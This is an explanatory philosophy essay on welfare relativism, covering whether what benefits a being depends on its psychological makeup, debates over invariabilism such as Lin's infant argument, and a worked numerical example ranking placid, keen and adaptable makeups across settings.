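# Welfare relativism and the ranking of psychological makeups

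## What does it mean to say that what benefits a being depends on its makeup?

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a being's life goes for it. Welfare relativism is the view that what benefits a being depends on its makeup, meaning its lasting psychological capacities, temperament, desires and dispositions to feel. Suppose a keeper puts two animals in one enclosure. One belongs to a species whose adults live alone and treat any neighbour as a threat, and the other to a species that lives in groups and grows distressed without company. The solitary animal hides and stops eating when the two are kept together, and the sociable one does the same when they are separated. Neither animal is making a mistake, because their different makeups make solitude good for one and bad for the other.

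A keeper who notices this knows how to house both animals, but does not yet know whether it is better to be one sort of animal than the other, or whether that question has an answer. Suppose the keeper had a drug that would make the solitary animal enjoy company for the rest of its life. Giving the drug would solve the housing problem, but it would not settle whether the keeper had benefited the animal. It would also leave open whether any general ethics could guide such choices for every kind of being whose makeup someone can alter or choose.

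### Welfare and basic benefits

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers mostly use the word "well-being" for what is non-instrumentally good for a person. Something can be good absolutely, without being good for anyone in particular, but a claim about welfare is always about what is good for some being. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, for example, is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Heathwood (2010) suggests in *Welfare* that perhaps some people deserve to be badly off, in which case what makes such a person's life worse for him makes the world better.

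The word "non-instrumentally" also matters. Psychologists and self-help books advise people to marry, exercise and keep up with friends. Heathwood points out that such advice, even if sound, concerns what causes a life to go well, and that a full justification of it must end in a claim about what is good in itself for the person. Solitude is good for the solitary animal, perhaps because it keeps the animal calm, and calm is good for the animal, perhaps because it is pleasant. If the explanation stops there, pleasure is a basic benefit, and solitude and calm are instrumental ones.

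The word "lasting" in the definition of makeup excludes passing states such as hunger. An animal benefits more from a meal when it is hungry than when it is full, but its makeup is the same in both cases.

### Where makeup enters the theories of welfare

Theories of welfare differ over what the basic benefits are, and as a result they give makeup different jobs to do.

According to hedonism, pleasure is the only basic benefit and pain the only basic harm. In the simplest version that Heathwood describes, the value of an episode of pleasure or pain depends on its intensity and duration, and the value of a life for the one who lives it is the balance of pleasure over pain. A being's makeup affects what benefits it only indirectly, by determining what it takes pleasure in. Hedonists hold that knowledge and friendship are good for most people because most people enjoy them, and that they are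 worthless for the rare person who gets no pleasure from them.

Desire theorists (Heathwood calls their view preferentism) hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. The desired thing has to come about; a feeling of satisfaction is a further good only if the person wants that too. On this view, a person's makeup directly affects what benefits them, because it includes their desires. Heathwood imagines a climber who has little interest in pleasure and wants to stand on all of the world's tallest peaks, and it is plausible that her life goes well to the extent that she climbs them. The theory needs some revision, since a person may want to drink from a glass without knowing that it holds sulphuric acid. The usual revision is to count only the desires that the person would have if fully informed and thinking clearly. But this idealized self might love caviar and experimental music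 that the actual person hates and would not benefit from receiving. The revision in effect replaces the person's makeup with another, and what suits the new makeup may not suit the actual person.

Defenders of objective-list theories hold that several basic goods, such as knowledge, friendship, freedom and creative activity, are good for a person whatever her leanings. Makeup matters least on these theories. It affects which of these goods a being can get and how easily, but not what is on the list. Heathwood's main objection is based on this limited role. A carpenter finds the highest forms of intellectual activity hollow and is much happier working at his trade and playing softball after work. It is hard to believe that going through the motions of studying organic chemistry for its own sake would make his life in any way better.

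Perfectionism, which Heathwood treats as a kind of objective-list theory, bases its list on the principle that what is fundamentally good for human beings is to cultivate the features that are essential to them or distinctive of them. If this principle extends to other species, makeup becomes central to what benefits a being, since beings with different capacities have different things to cultivate. What is good for a particular being also depends on whether the perfectionist means the nature of its species or its nature as an individual. A born recluse in a sociable species has the same good as its fellows and does badly at it if species nature is what matters, but has a good of its own if individual nature is.

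### Three strengths of welfare relativism

"What benefits a being depends on its makeup" can mean at least three things, and arguments about ranking makeups go wrong when people confuse these meanings.

The weakest reading is relativity of causes: different things produce the same basic benefits in beings with different makeups. If company gives the sociable animal the same calm enjoyment that solitude gives the other, the two animals differ only in what causes their enjoyment. Any theory of welfare can accommodate this. A hedonist expects different things to please different beings, and a desire theorist expects one event to satisfy one creature and frustrate another. An objective list theorist can grant that a lecture gives knowledge to one listener but not to another, and a perfectionist can grant that beings with different natures need different training. Relativity of causes also allows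 makeups to be ranked. If calm enjoyment is what matters, one can ask which animal gets more of it.

Some of the best-known examples of relativity show only that the same thing can affect different beings differently. Richard Kraut, who wants ethics to do without the idea of absolute goodness, points out that oats are good for horses but not for humans. Hurka (2020), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, replies that this example involves only instrumental value. Everyone can agree that oats have good effects in horses that they don't have in humans.

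Relativity of goods is the stronger claim that the basic benefits themselves differ from one makeup to another. For example, fellowship might be good in itself for the sociable animal, apart from any calm it brings, but not for the solitary animal. Perfectionists who think a being's capacities determine its good have to accept some version of this claim. Hedonists deny it. Desire theorists can accept it by treating each thing a being wants for its own sake as a basic good for that being, or deny it by treating the satisfaction of desire as a single basic good that comes in many forms. Their choice affects how different two lives look when compared.

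Relativity of goods makes lives harder to compare, because we have to judge how much fellowship in one life equals a given amount of some other good in another. We may be unable to know this, and there may not even be an exact answer. Still, the idea that different animals have different goods is compatible with one having a much better life than the other. The sociable animal in good company is plausibly better off than the solitary one in a crowd.

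Relativity of standards is the claim that statements about one thing being better or worse than another are true only relative to the standpoint of some makeup. This claim directly threatens comparisons between makeups. Suppose someone compares a sociable animal with a solitary one and says that the sociable animal, with its attachments and games, has the richer life. According to the relativist about standards, this may be true from a sociable standpoint and false from a solitary one, and there is no further fact about which animal's life is richer. Asking which makeup is better to have without naming a standpoint would then be like asking which of two towns is further away without saying from where.

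Different things can be good for different beings under the same standard. Hurka distinguishes two things people may mean when they call the value of welfare "relative". They may mean that its ground, the properties that make something valuable, is relational, or that the resulting value is. A relational ground does not entail a relational value. For instance, someone could hold that what is good in any being's life is the development of that being's capacities. What counts as good on this view will differ between a horse and a human, but the principle and the goodness it ascribes are the same for both.

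Hurka uses the distinction to argue, more radically, that "good for" adds nothing to ethics that "simply good" does not already supply. That conclusion is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article objects that the older version of the argument, from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, leaves out what is special about welfare, which is that it is good for individuals. One can accept this objection and still keep the distinction, which shows that a relativist about standards needs more than examples of creatures that thrive on different things. A separate question is whether different basic goods would mean different theories of welfare for different kinds of being, or whether one theory could cover them all, as invariabilists believe.

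### Does a person's good have to depend on her attitudes?

All these theories let makeup matter somewhere, but L. W. Sumner has argued that the objective ones do not let it matter in the right way. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), he made a person's welfare depend on that person's own interests and concerns, because welfare measures how a life is going from the standpoint of the person living it. He built on this in *The Subjectivity of Welfare* (1995), arguing that an adequate theory must account for the "subject-relativity" of welfare, the fact that it is value for the one who lives the life. Subjective theories do so by rooting welfare in the subject's attitudes. Objective theories cannot, by definition, appeal to attitudes, and he argues that the best attempts to find a substitute, which he credits to Aristotle and Moore, fail. He concludes that no objective theory of welfare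 can be correct.

Sobel (1997), who is also a subjectivist, objects in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare* to the words "by definition". On Sobel's reading, Sumner uses two definitions as if they were one. Sometimes a theory counts as subjective only if it says that nothing can benefit a person unless she has a favourable attitude towards it. At other times it is enough that the theory makes welfare depend at least in part on her attitudes. These definitions classify a mixed theory differently, and Sobel thinks the sensible objectivist will propose one. Such an objectivist can accept that which flavour of ice cream is better for a person surely depends partly on which she prefers, and still hold that living in a seriously unequal relationship is bad for her whatever she thinks of it. This theory is objective by the stricter definition, but it makes a good deal of her welfare depend on her attitudes.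 Sumner's complaint then has to be that objectivists cannot make welfare *completely* relative to the subject, and Sobel sees no clear reason why the need for some connection between a good and a person should require that much.

Sobel's other reply is that perfectionism can explain what makes a person's welfare hers without mentioning attitudes: the welfare is hers because the perfection is hers. Sumner had objected that someone at the end of her life could sensibly wonder whether it would have gone better for her had she cared less about perfection, so welfare and perfection cannot be the same value. Sobel answers that she could just as sensibly wonder whether it would have gone better had she spent less time pandering to her attitudes, so if the argument worked, it would refute subjectivism too. Sobel adds that people could once coherently wonder whether water was H2O, even though it is.

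None of this makes perfectionism true. Sobel admits some sympathy with the suspicion that it is the wrong kind of theory, and the carpenter and his unread chemistry are still a problem for it. But the exchange shows that little follows from subject-relativity alone. Some fact about a being has to connect it to its good, but Sumner's requirement does not specify which part of the being's makeup, such as its attitudes or its capacities, must provide that connection. The boundary between the two camps is also disputed. In Wall and Sobel (2025), *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall proposes to redraw it according to the role a theory gives to unwarranted attitudes.

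Kraut (2013) reports in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being* that Sumner's later book also required that a theory of well-being not pick out some kinds of human life as richer in welfare than others. Subject-relativity does not provide this neutrality. Kraut rejects the requirement but keeps the insight behind it, that many kinds of life are good for people to live. This seems right, because the fact that many makeups can do well does not support the claim that none does better than another.

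### Aristotle on humans and fish

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguishes the claim that what is good for a being depends on its species from the claim that some beings are better than others. He separates philosophical wisdom from practical wisdom, the ability to see what is good for oneself. What is white or straight is always the same, but what is healthy or good differs for humans and for fish. Practical wisdom therefore varies with the species, and Aristotle allows that even some lower animals have it, namely those with foresight about their own lives. No single wisdom covers the good of all animals, just as no single art of medicine covers all beings. Yet Aristotle also ranks beings in the same passage, writing that man is not the best thing in the world because other things are far more divine, most conspicuously the heavenly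 bodies.

The comparison with medicine leaves some doubt about how strong a relativity Aristotle has in mind. Fish and humans might need different treatment to reach the same condition, health, and that would be relativity of causes. Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* suggests a stronger relativity. Aristotle argues there that each activity has a pleasure that completes it, that different kinds of activity have different kinds of pleasure, and that each animal has its proper pleasure, as it has its proper function, so horses, dogs and humans enjoy different things. He quotes Heraclitus, an earlier Greek philosopher, as saying that donkeys would prefer sweepings to gold, because food is pleasanter to them. This is close to relativity of goods, since the donkey's pleasure differs from the philosopher's in kind as well as in source.

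Even so, Aristotle ranks pleasures in the chapter, placing those of sight above those of touch and those of thought above both. Where human beings disagree about what is pleasant, he takes the good person's judgment as the standard, much as a healthy person is a better judge of sweetness than someone with a fever. He uses this standard to correct other humans, but nowhere in the chapter does he say that the donkey's preferences are mistaken.

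Aristotle's ranking across species comes two chapters later and rests on contemplation. His case for the contemplative life includes the principle that what is proper to each thing is best and most pleasant for that thing, which sounds relativist. But he also holds that a life of contemplation is better than a merely human life, because a person lives it through something divine in him. According to the next chapter, the whole life of the gods is happy, human life is happy so far as it resembles their contemplation, and the other animals have no share in happiness because they cannot contemplate.

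Aristotle holds, without contradiction, that goods vary with the kind of being and that one standard ranks the kinds. Whether that standard is justified is less clear. Lockwood, in *The Politics of Non-Human Animal Pleasure in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, observes that Aristotle's zoology finds a continuum between humans and other animals, whereas his ethical and political works appear to treat them as different in kind, to illustrate human superiority and to justify using animals. A ranking that serves human interests can still be correct, but it needs an argument that would persuade someone with nothing to gain from it.

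There is also some doubt about what Aristotle is ranking. Hurka complains that commentators who describe the *Ethics* as a study of the "good for a human being" rarely explain whether they mean welfare, a good suited to human abilities, or a good that a human has reason to pursue. When Aristotle places the heavenly bodies above humans, he is comparing their excellence, and a more excellent thing need not be better off. Only the chapters on contemplation rank beings by how happy their lives are. That ranking depends on the claim that a creature unable to contemplate lacks something, though the donkey eating its sweepings shows no sign of feeling deprived.

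## Does one account of welfare hold for every kind of being?

Aristotle measures the donkey's life by contemplation, a good that no donkey can have. One natural response is that donkeys need their own theory of welfare. Invariabilism, the view that one theory of welfare is true of every being that has welfare, rules this out. Variabilism is the denial of invariabilism. In *Welfare Invariabilism*, Lin (2018) grants that variabilism is the natural starting point, since beings with welfare are so numerous and differ so much in their natures and capacities. He argues that these differences do not support it.

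### Fletcher's case for variabilism

Fletcher (2009), in *Rejecting Well-Being Invariabilism*, argues that hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists all wrongly assume that anything that is a basic benefit in one context must be a basic benefit in every other. Fletcher thinks many standard objections to their theories are really objections to this assumption.

Hedonists count every pleasure as a benefit, so they have to say that a terrorist who bombs a playground is better off for enjoying the suffering he causes. They also have to say that a man is better off for the pleasure of believing he is respected, even if his friends detest him and his colleagues mock him behind his back. Critics who raise these cases usually agree that some pleasures are good for people but deny that all are.

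Desire theorists have similar trouble with an example from Derek Parfit. Someone meets a likeable stranger who is ill, hopes the stranger will recover, and never sees him again. The stranger's recovery would satisfy this desire, but it is hard to see how it would make the life of the person who had the desire go better. Fletcher challenges list theorists with the case of two prisoners who have led identical lives of solitude and misery. Shortly before they die, someone leaves a note reading "Gorillas cannot swim" in one of the cells. The prisoner who gets the note had no wish to know this and takes no pleasure in it. If knowledge always benefits the person who has it, he dies slightly better off than the other prisoner.

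The obvious reply is to describe the benefits more carefully, for instance as knowledge of important truths and pleasure that is not based on a false belief. Fletcher asks whether anyone can specify which truths are important without meaning "the ones that benefit people", but allows that this may be possible. Even then, the refined benefits seem to have exceptions. A philosopher who wrongly thinks she has solved a problem may still benefit from her pleasure in it, and knowing the proof of Fermat's last theorem might do nothing for someone who is destitute. Fletcher also objects that the reply confuses what can benefit a being with the conditions under which it does, which a theory should keep separate. For example, one could hold that only pleasure can benefit anyone, and that it does so unless it is malicious, base or rooted in a false belief. Fletcher does not believe this theory, but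 it shows that a variabilist can still have general principles.

The example also shows that Fletcher's argument implies little about different kinds of being. The example is variabilist in Fletcher's sense, because the same pleasure can be a benefit in one context and not in another. But it could be true of every being that has welfare, which would make it invariabilist in Lin's sense. Fletcher's cases are all about human beings and give no reason to think that horses need a different theory. Calling truth a part of the benefit rather than a condition on it also makes no difference when we compare lives, since the deluded man's life is equally good for him either way. The ranking of makeups depends on whether the theory itself changes from one kind of being to another.

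### What could make a theory true only of some beings?

Frugé, in *Structuring Wellbeing*, reports two general arguments that Lin gives for invariabilism. First, a single theory is simpler and more unified, which counts in its favour if all else is equal. Second, there seems to be no good explanation of why a theory would be true of some beings and false of others.

*Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*, from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to allocate resources among animals, illustrates the second argument with a remark by Kraut. He wrote in 2007 that unimpeded flying is good for birds, and that what is good for an animal will not necessarily be the same across species. If flying were a basic benefit for birds but not for fish, saying that flying is good for birds would only repeat the claim, not explain it. Birds do need to fly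 to find food, reach mates and escape predators, but that makes flying an instrumental benefit. Fish need to move freely for much the same reasons.

Kraut could answer that flying exercises one of the bird's natural capacities, and that exercising such capacities is good in itself. This does explain why flying benefits the bird, but it applies equally to a fish's swimming. A perfectionist could state two theories, one for birds and one for fish, but the principle that each being benefits from perfecting its own nature explains both. So a single theory best explains why different things benefit the bird and the fish. Invariabilism also allows for benefits that some beings cannot get. Rethink Priorities points out that theoretical contemplation might be a basic benefit even though fish are unlikely to engage in it.

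These considerations create a presumption in favour of invariabilism but do not prove it. A theory can be simple and still give the wrong verdicts, and someone may yet find an explanation that Lin has not considered.

### The infant argument

Lin has a more specific argument against theories meant to apply only to beings with advanced minds. In *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*, he calls a theory sophisticated if it implies that something can be basically good for a being only if the being is related to it in a way that requires a fair amount of psychological sophistication. An example is the view that people benefit only from getting what they value, where valuing something involves believing that it is good. Hedonism is simple, since a being needs only the capacity for pleasure to do well. An objective-list theory is also simple if pleasure is on the list, even if other items require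 a developed mind.

No sophisticated theory can be true of newborn infants, because many of them do well without any beliefs about what is good. Lin allows, for the sake of argument, that such a theory might still be true of adults. He then imagines a newborn, Baby, who will grow into a typical adult. Suppose that hedonism is the correct theory for Baby now, and that he is doing very well because he has a great deal of pleasure and hardly any pain. As he grows up, his balance of pleasure and pain stays the same. When he becomes able to value things, the adult theory becomes true of him, but for a while he does not yet value anything. According to the adult theory, nothing is basically good for him then, so his welfare is zero at best.

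Baby has gone from doing very well to not doing well at all, and the only change in him is that he has gained a capacity. Lin finds it implausible that this could explain such a loss. He concludes that no sophisticated theory is true of adults either. In *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017), he also uses the argument against subjective theories.

Some philosophers defend theories on which welfare depends on different things for different beings. In *Human and Animal Well-Being* (2021), Bruckner proposes that animals benefit from satisfying their desires, whereas humans benefit from satisfying desires they can give reasons for. In *(Draft) In defence of welfare subjectivism* (2020), Davies makes a person's welfare depend on her judgments about what is good or bad for her, or on her desires if she is incapable of such judgments. Davies does not use desires for everyone because a person might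 want her life to go badly. If it does, she gets what she wants, which seems to make her life go better. A subjectivist may therefore need a complex attitude, such as judgment, for this adult and a simple one, such as desire, for infants.

### Can a variabilist smooth the transition?

A variabilist might say that the adult theory takes over gradually. Let P be the value of Baby's pleasures, V the value of his getting what he values, and c the degree to which he has developed the capacity to value things, from 0 to 1. His welfare W would then be:

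W = (1 − c)P + cV

If P stays at 10 and V stays at 0, Baby's welfare is 10 at birth, 5 when the capacity is half developed, and 0 when it is fully developed. The loss is slower but just as large, and it still has no good explanation.

Waiting until Baby first values something before applying the adult theory would not help much. The first thing he values might be a particular spoon, and his welfare would then fall from 10 to whatever having the spoon is worth to him. This example also answers the objection that Lin's original case is impossible because nobody able to value things could live among so many delights and value none of them, since Baby can value something and still lose most of his welfare.

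Another option is to count pleasure for adults at a reduced rate. At half the rate, Baby's welfare would fall from 10 to 5, a smaller loss but no easier to explain. If pleasure instead keeps its full weight, he loses nothing, and getting what he values benefits him further. This solves the problem, but it leaves no reason to think that the theory has changed. An invariabilist can say that pleasure and getting what one values belong on a single list, and that newborns can get only the first.

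Frugé cites Dale Dorsey, who responds differently. Dorsey accepts that welfare can change radically and explains this by changes in the being's attitudes. His explanation works for a child who starts to want friends and has none, but not for Baby in Lin's original case, who has acquired a capacity without acquiring any new wants or values.

Finally, a variabilist could deny that Baby's levels of welfare before and after the change belong on the same scale. We could not then say how far his welfare had fallen. But Lin can restate his objection without a shared scale, since Baby was doing well before and is not doing well now.

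The infant argument is therefore strong against theories that deny adults a benefit they grant to infants, but it does not refute every form of variabilism. It does not affect a view with one simple theory for birds and another for fish, because no bird grows into a fish. A weaker version of the argument appeals to evolution. If humans and their distant ancestors fall under different theories, then at some point a parent and child with almost identical minds also fell under different theories. That is awkward, but no individual loses a benefit, and many real distinctions have vague boundaries.

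### Do children need their own theory?

Philosophers of childhood have a similar dispute. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), requires a theory of welfare to cover all the core subjects of welfare judgments, including children, adults and animals. Skelton (2015), in *Utilitarianism, Welfare, Children*, rejects this requirement. A theory might be adequate for children but not for adults, which would make it limited in scope rather than false. Skelton adds that Sumner himself suggests that small children and adults fare well in different ways.

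Skelton's own theory is for young children such as toddlers. A young child fares well when she is happy in something worthy of happiness, such as intellectual activity, a loving relationship or play. Skelton argues that happiness is not enough by comparing two afternoons that would make a child equally happy, one with friends and one in front of the television. Most parents would think the first better for the child, even if it made no difference to her later happiness. Skelton also argues that happiness is necessary, using the example of a girl who works hard and happily for a place on the top ice hockey team but feels nothing once she is playing for it. Skelton thinks she is no longer faring well. Skelton thinks desire theories also fail for young children, who may not have enough desires to cover everything that is good for them. Appealing to what a child would want if she were fully informed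 doesn't solve this, since informing her that fully would turn her into an adult.

We learn a good deal about children from these arguments, but they do not show that adults need a different theory. As Skelton notes, some utilitarians already defend this kind of view, though without applying it to children. Adults can pursue worthwhile long-term projects that toddlers cannot, but both might benefit from happiness in what is worth doing. If adults could benefit without being happy, their welfare would differ from children's. The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks they can, and gives the example of someone who wants to publish a good novel and succeeds without experiencing the success. Skelton disagrees, asking whether the success would benefit the novelist if she were in an irreversible coma. This moves Skelton towards requiring happiness for adults too.

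Cormier and Rossi (2019) argue in *Is children's wellbeing different from adults' wellbeing?* that the same theory applies to children and adults. Such a theory has to explain why some things seem good only in childhood. A carefree attitude, for example, is charming in a child but often a fault in an adult. One explanation is that it can harm adults more, because they have projects and dependants to neglect. Autonomy is a harder case, since having others run their lives seems bad for adults but good for toddlers. A single theory could still say that directing one's own life benefits any being able to do it, and that toddlers are not yet able.

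### One link and many goods

Frugé offers a compromise that distinguishes what is good for a being from what makes it good for that being. Suppose a city's law forbids buildings of more than five storeys. A building over six storeys tall is illegal there because of its height, but only because the law sets that limit. Another city might allow taller buildings, but whether a building's height made it illegal would still depend on the law.

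In Frugé's theory, valuing plays the part of the law. Knowledge is good for someone who values it, and the benefit is the knowledge itself, not the satisfaction of an attitude. A dog can value having its hunger satisfied but cannot value playing free jazz, as the musician Ornette Coleman could. So different things are good for the dog and for Coleman, but whatever is good for either of them, or for any other being, is good for that being because it values it.

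The theory avoids Lin's argument only if infants can value things, and Frugé thinks they can. Valuing in this sense is an orientation towards things that presents them as good or bad for oneself, and it requires no beliefs or concepts. Frugé finds it plausible that infants and dogs have this orientation towards comfort and food. If so, something always counts as good for Baby, as long as he keeps valuing what he enjoys. Frugé admits that it is an empirical question which beings can value things in this way. But the less valuing requires, the harder it is to distinguish from wanting or liking, and the closer the theory comes to the simple ones that Lin prefers. Objectivists will also deny that valuing something can make it good.

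### Must a theory be neutral between ways of life?

A theory of welfare could cover every being and still not be allowed to rank them. Sumner also requires it to be neutral, without "any bias in favour of some particular goods or some preferred way of life". Kraut takes this to mean that a theory must not rate some kinds of human life as richer in welfare than others.

Requiring a theory of welfare to be unbiased between psychological makeups is different from forbidding it to rank them. Hedonism has no built-in preference for quiet lives or adventurous ones, but if quiet people turned out to enjoy their lives much more, a hedonist would conclude that they were better off. A rule against ranking would have to reject this conclusion whatever the evidence showed.

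Kraut, who rejects any such rule, also rejects Sumner's claim that a theory fails if it merely lists what is good for people without explaining why those things benefit them. Kraut proposes to start from a list that does justice to the many kinds of life that are good for people. He argues that we will then see what these lives have in common, namely their relationship to the flourishing of natural capacities. This standard allows for many good lives while leaving open that some are better than others. Skelton objects to neutrality, arguing that parents may properly prefer some forms of life for their children because those forms are better for the children. Skelton accepts only a weak version, on which a theory should not presuppose, for instance, that a life of planning is better than a spontaneous one. This version seems a sensible guard against parochialism, and it still allows us to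 rank makeups.

### A common currency or an exchange rate

If one theory of welfare is true of every being, it provides a common scale for comparing their lives. A hedonist can ask how much pleasure a dog, a toddler and an adult each have, though measuring it may be very difficult. A list theorist still has to decide how much friendship is worth a given amount of knowledge, but can use the same weighting for everyone. As Frugé notes, Lin's definition of invariabilism requires that the amount of benefit a being gets from a good be calculated in the same way for all.

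Frugé sets this part of the definition aside, so the compromise does not yet provide a currency. We may know that food is good for the dog and jazz is good for Coleman, because each values it, without knowing which benefits more. How strongly each values it might settle this, but that would be a further assumption, and we would need a way to compare how strongly a dog and a musician value things.

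Variabilists who want to rank makeups need an exchange rate between the goods of different beings, such as the solitary animal's calm and the sociable animal's fellowship. A rate that held for all beings would be a general truth about welfare, so variabilists who accepted one would concede part of what invariabilists believe. Without a rate, they have to accept that some comparisons have no answer, perhaps even comparisons within one life. Parents who make a child practise the piano give up some of the child's happiness for the sake of the adult she will become. If separate theories of welfare apply to children and adults, and there is no rate between them, there may be no fact about whether the practice is worth it for her. Yet almost everyone thinks that an hour of practice a week can be worth it and that eight hours a day would usually be too much.

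## If each makeup has its own good, can makeups still be ranked?

Parents who give up some of a child's fun so that she can become a musician judge roughly how much of one kind of good is worth giving up for another. Whether whole makeups can be compared in this way depends on what it means to rank them. The claim that a sociable makeup is better than a solitary one could mean four different things.

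People who rank a sociable makeup above a solitary one could mean that it is better for its bearer, who will have a better life than a solitary being. They could mean that it makes its bearer a better specimen of some kind, as a sensitive nose makes a better bloodhound. They could mean that it is better absolutely, so that a world is to that extent better for containing it, regardless of who benefits. Or they could mean that it is better from every standpoint, so that solitary and sociable beings would both rank it higher if they judged by their own concerns.

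One of these claims can be true without the other. A dog that starts at every noise may be an excellent guard dog but live in constant alarm. Tomlin (2018), in *Saplings or Caterpillars?*, distinguishes between how well a life goes from the inside and its importance or moral status. He imagines Jimmy, who is happy, wealthy and healthy, and Jen, who is none of these things. Jimmy's life is going better than Jen's, but it doesn't follow that he matters more. Tomlin worries that philosophers who compare children with adults confuse the two questions. The rationality and moral responsibility that children lack may give adults a certain status without making their lives go any better.

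A makeup can also be better for its bearer even if beings with other makeups don't prefer it. A solitary animal might recoil from company even if sociable animals have much better lives. And beings can agree and be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two people who both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances of winning. Solitary and sociable beings might likewise agree that a third makeup is best only because both have false beliefs about what it is like.

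### Must "better" mean better of a kind?

In *Good and Evil*, the philosopher Peter Geach (1956) argues that "good" always means good of some kind. He starts from a difference between "red" and "big". A red book is a book and is red. But we cannot split "big flea" into "big" and "flea", or a big flea would be a big animal. Geach thinks "good" works like "big". If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, we can work out together that it is a red car. We could not work out in this way that it is a good car, because we need to know what the thing is before we can tell whether it is good.

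Some nouns are too general to supply a standard for what counts as good or bad. Geach says that it would be senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event. It was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. "Makeup" may be as general as "event". We have some idea of what makes a good leopard or a good wolf, but we can't use the standard for leopards to compare a leopard with a wolf.

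Even if Geach is right, we can still ask which makeup is better for its bearer, because that question specifies the respect in which we are comparing them. His own example shows that we can sometimes compare things of different kinds. What counts as "big" depends on the noun that follows, yet a small elephant is bigger than a big flea, because both have a size. We can't tell from the grammar of "good" whether there is similarly a single quantity, welfare, that leopards and wolves both have.

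### Does the ranking need absolute goodness?

G. E. Moore thought that absolute goodness was the only kind. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) asks what someone could mean by "my own good". He argues that a pleasure can belong to me without its goodness belonging to me. If I call the pleasure my own good, I can only mean that it is good absolutely that I have it. Everyone else then has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do. On this view, calling a placid makeup better for its bearer than a keen one can only mean that it is better absolutely that the bearer has what the placid makeup brings.

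Kraut takes the opposite view in his book *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011). According to Arpaly's (2013) review of the same title, Kraut compares absolute goodness to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed explained burning. He thinks that talk of either makes sense, but that neither exists and we can explain everything without them. Pleasure is good for the person who feels it, and on Kraut's view this already gives us a reason to pursue it. He sees nothing to gain from adding that it is also good absolutely, which would give it a "double value". However, *In defence of good simpliciter* (Cosker-Rowland, 2015) argues that neither Kraut nor Geach gives us good reason to reject absolute goodness.

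We can rank makeups by welfare without settling this dispute. A follower of Moore can treat welfare as the part of absolute goodness that is found in a being's life. Kraut doesn't appeal to absolute goodness, but still believes that a good human life is better than a good canine life, even though we normally judge how well a dog is doing by the standards for dogs. Moore and Kraut disagree about whether there is also a property of absolute goodness. Moore thought that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody were there to see either. According to Arpaly, Kraut tries to accommodate this judgment, but denies that the beautiful world would have more of a property called goodness.

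Kraut also suggests that a perfectly healthy human is healthier than a perfectly healthy dog. Arpaly finds this counterintuitive, and it does seem that a dog in perfect health is as healthy as anything can be. Size is different, since a fully grown flea is still tiny. If welfare is like health, every makeup may be equally good for its bearer in ideal circumstances, but if it is like size, some makeups may allow for better lives than others even then.

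### Three makeups in two settings

To separate these possibilities, let W(x, m) be the welfare of a being with makeup m in circumstances x. Consider three makeups, placid, keen and adaptable, and suppose for now that we can measure welfare under all three on one scale.

| Makeup | Quiet setting | Eventful setting |
|---|---|---|
| Placid | 6 | 3 |
| Keen | 2 | 9 |
| Adaptable | 7 | 10 |

Placid beings do better in the quiet setting than in the eventful one, while keen and adaptable beings do better in the eventful one, so we cannot say which setting is better without saying for whom. But adaptable beings do better than the other two in both settings. In the quiet setting, adaptable beings score 7, placid beings 6 and keen beings 2. In the eventful setting, adaptable beings score 10, keen beings 9 and placid beings 3. Different makeups can therefore have different ideal circumstances even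 though one of them is better to have in every setting.

An adaptable being is better off than a placid one whatever setting each is in, because the lowest score for an adaptable being is 7 and the highest for a placid one is 6. Adaptable beings are not always better off than keen ones, because a keen being in the eventful setting scores 9, which is more than an adaptable being scores in the quiet setting.

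Neither placid nor keen is better in both settings. If we compare them at their best, keen wins by 9 to 6. At their worst, placid wins by 3 to 2. We could instead compare their expected welfare, the average of their scores weighted by how likely each setting is. If p is the chance of quiet, then:

Placid: 6p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 3p

Keen: 2p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 7p

Placid has the higher expected welfare only if 3 + 3p is greater than 9 − 7p, which means p must be greater than 0.6.

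This calculation assumes that both beings face the same chance of quiet, but a being's makeup can affect which setting it ends up in. Suppose placid beings seek out quiet and find it 90% of the time, while keen beings avoid it and end up there only 20% of the time. The expected score is then 5.7 for placid beings and 7.6 for keen ones. An adaptable being that always stayed in the quiet setting would score 7, less than the keen being can expect, even though the adaptable makeup does better than the keen one in each setting. To compare makeups properly, we have to consider which circumstances each one tends to bring about, as well as how well it does in them.

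### Rankings that depend on the environment

"Placid is better than keen" is true in the quiet setting and false in the eventful one. The claim is still not a matter of opinion, because once we say which environment we mean, it is either true or false, and beings of every makeup could agree on it.

The claim that one makeup is better in all circumstances is much stronger, and the table does not establish it even for adaptable. In a third setting, such as long confinement, adaptable beings might score 1 and placid beings 4. Adaptable would still be better in the two original settings, and we could still recommend it to anyone sure to live in one of them. When someone claims that a makeup is better to have, it therefore helps to know which environments they have considered.

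A ranking of makeups can be complete or partial. In a complete ranking, for any two makeups, either one is better or they are equally good. If we count one makeup as better only when it is better in both settings, the ranking is partial. It puts adaptable above placid and keen but does not rank those two against each other, even though the table lets us compare their welfare exactly in each setting. We could complete the ranking by using expected welfare, but we would then need to know the chance of quiet and have a reason to prefer expected welfare to a more cautious rule, such as choosing the makeup with the better worst outcome.

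### What if each makeup has its own scale?

So far we have assumed that one scale covers all three makeups. Suppose we double placid's scores and leave the others unchanged, so that placid gets 12 in quiet and 6 in the eventful setting. Comparisons within placid do not change, because quiet is still twice as good for placid beings as the eventful setting. But adaptable no longer scores highest in quiet, where it gets 7 and placid gets 12. Placid's best score is now higher than keen's best score, and placid has higher expected welfare than keen whenever the chance of quiet is greater than 3/13, or about 0.23, instead of 0.6.

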